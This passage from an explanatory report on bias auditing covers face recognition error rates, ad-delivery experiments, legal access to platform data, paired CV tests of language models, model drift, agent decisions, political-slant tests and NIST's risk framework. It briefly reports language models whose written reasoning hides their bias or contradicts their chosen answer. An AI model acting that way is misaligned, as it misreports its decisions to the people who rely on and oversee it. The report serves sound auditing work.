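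False non-matches followed a different pattern, which depended on the type of photograph. In arrest photographs, taken with standardised equipment, they were more common among Asian people and American Indians. In the lower-quality border photographs, they were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that bad lighting can underexpose dark skin, and that a fixed camera may catch very tall or short people at an angle. Better photography can reduce these errors, but it does much less to reduce false matches, which mostly occur because the software scores two people's faces as similar.

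### Why the two errors must be kept apart

A single error rate can hide differences in how a face recognition system fails for each group. Suppose a system makes 1,000 same-person and 1,000 different-person comparisons in each of two groups. Group A has 30 false non-matches and two false matches, while group B has two false non-matches and 30 false matches. The overall error rate is 1.6% for both groups. If the system unlocks phones, people in group A will have to try again more often, and strangers will more easily open phones belonging to group B. If a shop uses it to spot suspected thieves, customers from group B will face more false accusations.

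Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, so an auditor needs both error rates for each group at that threshold. Grother and colleagues object that most academic studies instead set the same false match rate for every group and then compare false non-matches. This effectively gives each group its own threshold and hides the larger disparity.

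Tiny false match rates can matter a great deal when the system searches a large database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. Multiplying each rate by the number of people it applies to gives:

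Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2

Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

About 200 of every 1,000 searches for women who are not in the database would return somebody else, compared with eight of every 1,000 searches for men. (The exact figure for women is closer to 180, because one search can produce several false matches.)

In police investigations, face recognition software may return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. A search for someone who isn't in the database then returns only people who don't match, and an officer has to reject them all. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, and gives the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks as examples.

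### The latest NIST results

Large disparities persist in some products. NIST slides updated in December 2025 give results for searches of a database of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and four regions of birth. With one algorithm, false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

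Some of this comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women but only 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman had many more chances of a false match. After an adjustment for group size, the estimated false match rate for West African women was about 60 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm, and about four times with another.

Age can widen the gap further. In one-to-one comparisons, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

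NIST says that some developers have reduced these differences since 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* also reported progress in an earlier follow-up, but noted that the amount of progress was hard to measure. NIST now summarises each algorithm's disparity by dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. The ratio makes algorithms easier to compare, but an algorithm with a low ratio can still have a high error rate for every group.

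Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are much better than those from real cameras. NIST replies that its tests find large differences in false matches even with good photographs, and accepts that nobody fully knows how poor photographs change those differences. Developers may also submit prototypes that differ from the products they sell. NIST therefore advises owners to test their own system, and to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. A stricter threshold causes more missed matches for everybody.

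### Who sees an advertisement

Online advertising is harder to audit because several parties influence who sees an ad. The advertiser chooses an audience, other advertisers bid for the same people, and the platform decides which ad each person sees. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that a search for a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record than a search for a name associated with white people. She could not tell whether the advertiser or Google's software was responsible.

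Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran the science careers advertisement that SP 1270 describes for their study *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). It appeared on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted both men and women, but fewer women saw it because women cost more to reach. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the disparity. Lambrecht and Tucker found similar patterns on other platforms. Because they tested only one advertisement, they could not show whether its content also affected delivery.

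For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different advertisements on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that competition from other advertisers would affect them all alike. An advertisement for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

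Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter files, which record it. They targeted Black voters in some areas and white voters in others, then inferred race from Facebook's reports of where people saw the ads. They also swapped the areas to check that location was not causing the difference.

In another experiment, researchers made ad pictures almost completely transparent. People saw blank images, but software could still read them, and ad delivery remained skewed. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's automated image analysis must have played a part.

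Ads for lumber jobs may reach fewer women because fewer women are qualified for them. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. They advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. On Facebook, the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. They found the same kind of skew on Facebook in ads for software engineers and sales staff, but no evidence of it on LinkedIn.

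Differences in qualification cannot easily explain these results. But the design measures only the gap between two advertisements, so it would detect no problem if a platform showed both to audiences that were 70% male.

Under its settlement with the US government, Meta, Facebook's owner, later changed how it delivers housing advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana and colleagues found that the change reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. The change would look like a success in an audit that checked only the proportions in each group.

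### Legal risks in the United States

Many platforms' terms of service forbid scraping and fake accounts. In 2014 researchers were more afraid of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One member of Sandvig's team had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

That risk has since fallen. In a case that Sandvig and other researchers brought, a federal district court ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. The following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access.

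Researchers can still face civil claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A lower court later held that the scraping company, hiQ Labs, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part by hiring people to log in under false identities. Sandvig and colleagues had expected hired people to be safer than software, but this case suggests that they are not safe if they pretend to be someone else.

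A platform can also stop an audit without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the advertisements shown to volunteers. Facebook cited users' privacy, although the volunteers had agreed to take part.

### Access to platform data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 creates two routes to this data, both for research into "systemic risks", which include discrimination.

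The first route covers public data, such as posts and view counts. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can apply to the platform for access. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

The second route covers internal data, such as records of how a platform recommends content. It has been fully available since the detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then order the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the order if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

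Platforms have not always complied. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had barred even eligible researchers from scraping.

These rules don't help with most of the systems that bias auditors want to test. A company that sells CV screening software to a few hundred employers has far fewer than 45 million users, so Article 40 gives researchers no right to its data.

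## Auditing language models

A CV screener that only selects or rejects people gives an auditor one result per applicant to count. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a prompt, which is the instructions and material that a user gives it. An employer can use one model to score CVs, summarise them, suggest salaries and draft rejection letters, and the model may treat groups equally in one task but not in another. There is also often no label to compare the model's output with. For example, nobody can say which of two reference letters is correct, so an auditor can't calculate a true positive rate for them. Auditors therefore rely heavily on paired tests.

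### How the prompt changes the result

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much a bias score depends on how the auditor asks the question. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five wordings with the same meaning. The answer changed across wordings for 17.1% of model-statement pairs. Part of this variation was random. Even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, asking the same question three times produced different answers in 6.3% of cases. Using three different wordings raised this to 10.5%.

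The format of the test can also change how models rank. When Gan and colleagues put the same statements into four common formats, they found that in nine of the 28 possible pairs of models, the model that looked less biased in one format looked more biased in another. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), which tests models in Bangla and English, reports that Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one Bangla prompt and the most biased under another, although a change in the software running the model may have contributed.

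Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it. When *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate on questions about intelligence from 10% to 61%. An auditor who scored only the answers would be comparing the two scales on very different sets of questions.

Spreading the questions over many prompt templates reduces error. Gan and colleagues found that, with 200 questions per model, using a single template gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points, while drawing at random from 360 templates reduced it to 1.9. They measured the error against the average over all 360 templates, which may not resemble the prompts employers write.

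### A paired CV test, from template to estimate

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a paired test using 6,006 real job postings and four invented candidates for each. Each template contained a posting followed by a candidate's education, work history, age and gender, with a blank for the name. They filled each blank once with a distinctively White name and once with a distinctively Black one, which gave 24,024 pairs.

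The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature to zero and excluded any reply that contained neither word.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated both candidates alike in the other 22,628. The estimated gap is:

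(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The test for chance again uses only the pairs with mixed results:

z = (953 − 443) ÷ √(953 + 443) = 13.6

This z is somewhat too large, because the four pairs for one posting are not independent. If something in a posting makes the model sensitive to names, it may affect all four. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. The interval accounts for variation between postings but not between prompts, since they used only one prompt. An auditor would have to repeat the test with several wordings to account for both.

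Most products run at a temperature above zero, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a single pair of prompts is unreliable evidence of bias. If a model accepts a borderline CV 60% of the time regardless of the name, and an auditor submits it once under each of two names, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). These differences cancel out over many pairs.

A gap of 2.1 percentage points in acceptance rates means an impact ratio of 0.98 if the model accepts 90% of White-named candidates, but 0.65 if it accepts 6%.

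### Two studies with opposite results

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models moderately favoured women and ethnic minorities. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a strong preference for White names and a weaker one for male names in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The study ranked CVs by how close their numbers were to those of the job description.

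| | Gaebler and colleagues | Wilson and Caliskan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight chat models | Three embedding models |
| Applications | 801 real applications for teaching jobs, with interview transcripts | 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations |
| Signal of group | Name, title and pronouns | First name |
| Output | A hiring score from 1 to 5 | A ranking by similarity |
| Measure | Average difference in score | Share of tests with a significant difference in the top 10% |
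| Race | Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates generally scored higher than White ones | White names preferred in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% |
| Sex | Women scored higher than men | Male names preferred in 51.9% of tests, female names in 11.1% |

The choice of names may explain much of the measured bias. In Wilson and Caliskan's main test, which favored White names, those names were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black male names, to reflect the US population. With equally common names, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. Matching the frequencies isolates the effect of race better, but real applicants' names are not matched, so an auditor could defend either choice and should report results from both.

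The studies also differed in the jobs they covered. Gaebler and colleagues studied only teaching, and secondary school teaching was one of only two occupations in which Wilson and Caliskan found any preference for Black names.

Another possible cause is the models' training. Developers give chat models a final round of training to prevent offensive or discriminatory replies, and Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this may itself introduce biases. The embedding models' extra training mainly taught them to find and compare documents. Neither study tested this explanation.

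The headline figures also measure different things. The 85.1% is how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data to measure the size of the differences. For one of the models, they compared White and Black men among the top 50 candidates for each job and found an average impact ratio of 0.763. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of cases and below a stricter threshold of 0.666 in 21%.

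Even these figures probably overstate the bias. The calculation always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so chance alone would usually put the ratio below 1. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a White or a Black man, the average ratio would be about 0.81, and 48% of the ratios would fall below 0.8. The right baseline may be higher, because many copies of the same CV were competing and so the real selections were not independent. The direction of the bias is much clearer than its size, since White men's names were preferred to Black men's in all 27 tests.

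Gaebler and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the prompt. They translated the prompt into other languages and back to get four new wordings, left out the interviews, and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. They also told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. The pattern held each time, but they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

### Newer models and more realistic tests

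Gao and colleagues ran their test on 14 models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, which favoured women and minorities in the teaching study. The task can evidently change the direction of the bias even within one family of models.

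Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five older models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation for each version. Every model's average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The job lists differed only slightly, with a few more managerial posts for men. The recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive.

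The wording of the CVs contributed to these differences. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. A model that favours women for interviews could therefore still suggest paying them less, and an audit of only one of these tasks would miss the bias in the other.

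Realistic detail can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to be selective to hiring prompts. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in tests without these details, no longer prevented the bias, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. They recommend correcting the model's internal activity instead of relying on the prompt.

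*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure in Japan, where five models favoured women even when prompted to disregard names and gender. The way an employer chains tasks together can also affect bias. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models that scored CVs directly showed a directional bias compared with models that scored a summary written by another model.

### When the model changes after the audit

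Employers usually access language models over the internet, and the provider can change or withdraw a model at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit's results last under these conditions. He asked models to decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. Each comparison used the same business pitch and changed only the founder's gender, origin and university.

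Each founder had one of 36 names, from six origin groups, and had attended one of six universities. Three were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Four models took the test in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, six models each judged six different pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

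The main result concerns elite education, which Facchini chose because the effect was large enough to track. Elite education is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not argue that favouring it is unfair. The table shows how much more money, on average, the models gave to founders from elite universities. The effect size in brackets is this difference divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the amounts.

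| Provider | Model and result, September 2025 | Model and result, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: €16,950 (0.47) | GPT-4.1: €12,966 (0.37) |
| OpenAI | No separate original | GPT-5.6 Sol: €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash: €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: €31,421 (0.24) | V4 Pro: €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | Large 2411: €24,084 (0.23) | Large 2512: €19,691 (0.51) |
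| Anthropic | Not tested | Claude Fable 5.1: €36,709 (0.71) |

GPT-4.1 was the only model still available under the same name and accessible in the same way a year later. Its biases had changed even though the prompts were identical. The advantage for elite founders shrank by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared. Compared with attending an American university, the penalty for attending a Chinese one fell by 60% and the penalty for attending a British one fell by 79%.

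Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single change passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or replaced it with another, and the 2025 replies do not show which model produced them.

The newer models still favored elite founders, but the size or form of the preference often changed. The change was clearest in DeepSeek's models. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only these amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk. Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day, so for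 the other three providers, the effect of replacing the model can't be separated from the effects of other changes over the year between tests.

The preference for elite founders appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An old audit would therefore have given the correct direction for this bias but the wrong size.

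Results changed much more for some models than for others. GPT-4.1's result was almost the same after five weeks, but Claude Fable 5.1's effect size rose from 0.71 to 0.88 with no change in the model's name. Because Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, nobody can tell whether Claude had changed or its results vary that much between runs.

Providers promise little warning of changes to their models. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a model range from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before shutting down models like GPT-4.1, but in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for that model. Mistral also gave three months' notice instead of six. On 8 October, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the switch in a list of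 changes on its website, but not in the replies.

Facchini proposes that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, even if the previous one has not expired. Providers would have to announce changes in advance and name the model in every reply. Auditors would keep the exact prompts and test a provider's successive models for the same bias instead of certifying just one. These measures would catch announced replacements such as Google's, but would not have caught the change in Claude, whose replies carried the same model name both times. The organisation using a model would therefore also need to monitor it between audits.

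The study covers only one kind of decision. Its author developed the main hypotheses after seeing the data from the first two rounds. ChatGPT generated the founders' names, and nobody checked how people perceive those names. The results for origin are the least certain, because each group had only three male and three female names.

### Bias in what agents do

An agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking a flight. It may express no opinion about any group and still choose a cheaper, slower flight because it has assumed that its user is poor. A test of the model's stated views would miss this. Views and choices can differ even within one reply. When Gan and colleagues required models to choose an answer and explain it, the explanation conflicted with the choice in 34% of replies.

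Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for implicit bias in everyday decisions. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a situation with two reasonable options for each activity. The model then played 20 invented characters from each group, defined by race, gender or political ideology, and chose an option for each character.

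The groups' choices differed significantly in each of the 506 situations collected. Only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters of every other ideology did. Every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, while White, Black and Asian characters chose it 57% of the time. An agent that telephones a clinic instead of booking online may leave its user with no record to support a later complaint.

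In nearly half of the situations, the model had all 20 characters in at least one group make the same choice, as if their group determined it, even though the characters were otherwise very different.

The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. When a situation showed no significant difference, they could have the model write up to three more. Even with no bias at all, testing four situations for each of the 804 combinations at the 5% significance level would have produced about 150 false positives, so chance cannot explain most of the 506 cases.

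Two other models ranked the groups' choices in a similar order in over 92% of the 306 cases rerun. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because those models played the same characters, whose personalities and preferences were written by a language model. The stereotypes may already have been in those descriptions. Real agents also usually have to infer who their users are.

Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved review. Participants prioritized decisions with high stakes and cases where a whole group behaved identically. The size of the disparity mattered only for political ideology. Some participants dismissed a disparity because it matched their stereotypes. One objected to a finding that male characters called caregivers more often, saying that women are more attentive to children. Members of the public can raise concerns that a metric misses,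 but they can also approve a familiar prejudice.

### Tests of political slant

Political opinion is not a protected attribute in most US discrimination law. Developers still test for political slant because millions of people ask their models about politics, and because US federal agencies now have rules on ideological neutrality for the models they buy. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from different political positions and with varying degrees of emotion. Another language model graded the replies for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, escalating the user's charged language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason.

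OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better on political bias than their predecessors, and that emotionally charged questions produced the most bias. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any political bias. That figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and software, so if 1% of replies concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

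Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair made the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A grader may share the slant of the models it grades, so Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

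These tests define neutrality differently, so a model can pass one and fail the other. A model that refuses every political request treats both sides equally but helps neither. A model that adds its own opinion to every essay, siding with the left and the right equally often, also treats both sides equally but breaks OpenAI's rule against personal opinions.

Treating both sides equally is also hard to defend when the evidence strongly favours one. A model that writes equally confident essays for and against the safety of vaccines misleads readers. The auditor has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and people disagree about that along political lines. They also disagree about where the centre is, since a moderate position on health care in the United States would be well to the right in much of Europe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political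 bias. Readers therefore need the list of topics and the grading instructions to interpret a slant score.

### Do test scores predict harm?

None of these hiring studies followed real applicants through a decision that a language model had influenced, so the link between a test score and actual harm is mostly an inference. As far as Gaebler and colleagues know, the Texas school district whose applications they used does not use algorithms to assess candidates.

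Auditing a model for harm is difficult partly because the harm depends on how an employer uses the score. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, but group B's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower than group A's. If the employer interviews the top half of group A and applies the same cutoff to group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, which is above the four-fifths threshold. If it interviews only the top 2% of group A, the ratio falls to 0.78, which is below the threshold.

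Name tests also miss indirect bias. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, and the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

Auditors can make their tests more predictive by using the employer's own prompt, job descriptions, model version and cutoff. They would then need the employer's records to compare the results with the model's real recommendations and the recruiters' final decisions.

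## NIST's framework for acting on bias findings

Once an auditor has reported that the CV screener's impact ratio is 0.76, someone at the company has to decide whether to keep the software, change it or drop it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) gives a way to organise that decision. NIST released version 1.0 for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework covers seven qualities of a trustworthy system, one of which includes managing harmful bias. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each part of the framework.

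### Four functions

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies to the whole organisation, and the other three can apply to a particular system.

The company governs the CV screener by giving someone authority over it, deciding how much disparity to tolerate and setting up a testing team separate from the developers. It maps the screener's risks by writing down what the screener is for, whom it might harm and how. At this point someone might notice that the labels are recruiters' past ratings, or that the software marks applicants down for career gaps.

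Measuring covers the metrics and statistical tests. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's page on this function, advises starting with the most serious risks and documenting any that the organisation will not or cannot measure. If the employer never learns how good its rejected applicants were, it cannot measure the true positive rate and should document that.

Under NIST's *Manage* function, the company first decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it at all. It then has four ways to respond to a serious risk. It could mitigate the disparity by changing the model, avoid it by going back to reading CVs by hand, or accept it and record why. It could also transfer the risk through insurance or a contract with the vendor, which may protect the company's finances but doesn't help rejected applicants.

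NIST calls any risk that remains "residual risk" and advises disclosing it to those who buy or use the system. A vendor that followed this advice would tell an employer about the 0.76 before the sale.

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A company that ranks risks this way may neglect small groups. If a fault rejects all eight women over 50 from group B, they lose at most eight interviews, so the fault could rank below one that slightly lowers the chances of hundreds of people. The Playbook's section on fairness partly corrects for this with guidance for assessors to consider small groups and individuals.

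### The fairness assessment

That section is Measure 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST suggests that the organisation first identify the types of harm. It lists five, which are applied to hiring software in the table.

| Type of harm | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| Allocational | A qualified applicant loses an interview |
| Quality of service | The software cannot read CVs with foreign qualifications |
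| Representational | Its summaries describe one group's careers in less respectful language |
| Stereotyping | It suggests care work to women and management to men with the same record |
| Erasure | The application form has no option for some people's gender, so they vanish from the results |

The assessors then identify the groups that might be harmed, including intersectional groups and people who fare worse than others in their own group. NIST recommends involving the affected communities, who may know of problems missing from the company's records.

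The next step is to measure the harm, using a general fairness metric where one is appropriate and metrics designed for the setting. For the screener, the general metric might be equal opportunity. The screener satisfies this metric because it selects 80% of qualified applicants in each group. A carers' organisation might suggest also checking qualified applicants who have had a career gap. Suppose 20 of group B's 60 qualified applicants have had one, and the screener selects ten of them and 38 of the other 40. The group's overall selection rate is still 80%, but it is 50% for applicants with a gap and 95% for those without one.

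Assessors then examine the differences they have found. NIST advises a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a result depends on uncertain data or assumptions. The screener rejected 112 applicants from group B who were labeled unqualified. If ten of those labels are wrong, the group has 70 qualified applicants instead of 60, and its true positive rate falls from 80% to 69%, which would be enough to undermine the finding of equal opportunity.

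NIST also suggests that organisations record the metrics they considered but did not use, which makes it harder to try several and report only the most flattering. For substantial differences, NIST recommends bringing in experts who know the setting to find the cause.

A system can score well on these metrics and still be unfair. NIST warns that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across groups can still be inaccessible to some disabled people. The assessment also deals mainly with statistical and computational bias, so Measure 2.11 includes separate suggestions for human and systemic bias.

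### Setting limits in advance

NIST then tells organisations to define how much disparity is acceptable and what action to take if a disparity exceeds that limit. It doesn't give a number, but says the limit should reflect the law, ethical standards and the organisation's own policies and business requirements.

A company could write a rule like the following one before it sees any results. This example is invented, and its limits have no legal force.

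| Result from at least 500 applicants | Action |
|---|---|
| Impact ratio of at least 0.9, and true positive rates no more than 5 points apart | Keep using the screener and test again in three months |
| Impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.9, or true positive rates 5 to 10 points apart | Keep using it, but find the cause within 30 days |
| Impact ratio below 0.8, or true positive rates more than 10 points apart | Suspend it until the head of hiring approves a correction, or evidence that it measures what the job requires |

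If a result fits more than one row, the company takes the stricter action. It would therefore suspend the CV screener, even though the screener's true positive rates are equal.

The company also has to decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. The 95% interval around the observed ratio of 0.76 runs from 0.63 to 0.92, which spans all three rows. Acting on the observed ratio catches problems sooner but produces more false alarms. Waiting until the whole interval is below 0.8 would take thousands more applicants, and the screener would keep rejecting people in the meantime.

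Writing the rule first matters because a company that already knows its ratio is 0.76 can set the limit at 0.75. The screener would pass, and the company would still have defined an acceptable difference, as NIST suggests.

### Correcting the model

Developers can correct a model before, during or after training. Each approach can reduce a disparity, but the legal risk generally grows as the correction gets closer to the decision about an individual.

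Before training, they can reweight the data, a method in a 2012 paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders that NIST lists among its references. Suppose past recruiters selected 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and the groups are the same size. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

Weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

Selected people get a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8, in group A and 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or 1.33, in group B. Rejected people get weights of 1.2 in group A and 0.86 in group B. In the weighted data, both groups have a selection rate of 40%, so a model trained on it is less likely to favor group A. The model may still treat the groups differently when it is used on new applicants, and correcting one disparity can create another, as happened when Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare-fraud model.

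During training, developers can penalise the model for disparities as well as mistakes:

Total penalty = error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

Suppose one version of the model has an error rate of 15% and a gap of 12 percentage points, while another has an error rate of 17% and a gap of 4 points. With λ at zero, training favours the first. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.21 and 0.19, so it favours the second. The two versions tie when λ is 0.25. The company cannot work out from the mathematics how many extra mistakes a smaller gap is worth.

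After training, developers can change how the company uses the model's scores without changing the model itself. The simplest correction is a lower cutoff for group B.

In US hiring, that last correction is usually illegal if the groups are defined by race or sex. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A CV screener would probably count as an employment test.

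The law is less clear about corrections before and during training. These corrections use group membership to build the model, but the finished model can apply one rule to everybody without knowing anyone's group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The court held that an employer could take such race-based action only if it had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the court said that Title VII lets employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

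Reweighting looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, but a court could disagree, especially if the employer retrained the model after seeing who had failed. The defence would also be harder to make if courts adopted the Justice Department's narrower view of disparate impact, because fewer employers could show that they faced liability.

### Choosing a less discriminatory model

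A company can often avoid group-specific corrections by building several models and comparing them, because models with the same overall accuracy can make mistakes on different people and so produce different disparities. Measure 2.11 includes this option, advising organisations to consider bias openly and deliberately when they select a model.

Suppose the developer removes commuting distance from the CV screener, and this changes the results for group B but not for group A.

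| | Original | Without commuting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, qualified and selected | 48 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Group B, unqualified and selected | 28 of 140 | 31 of 140 |
| Group B, selection rate | 38% | 41% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy, both groups together | 80% | 80% |

The new model selects three more qualified people and three more unqualified ones, so its accuracy doesn't change. No applicant's score depends on their group, because the company used group membership only to compare the two models. Choosing between models this way is usually safer than using separate cutoffs, though a rejected applicant might still argue that the company chose the model because of race.

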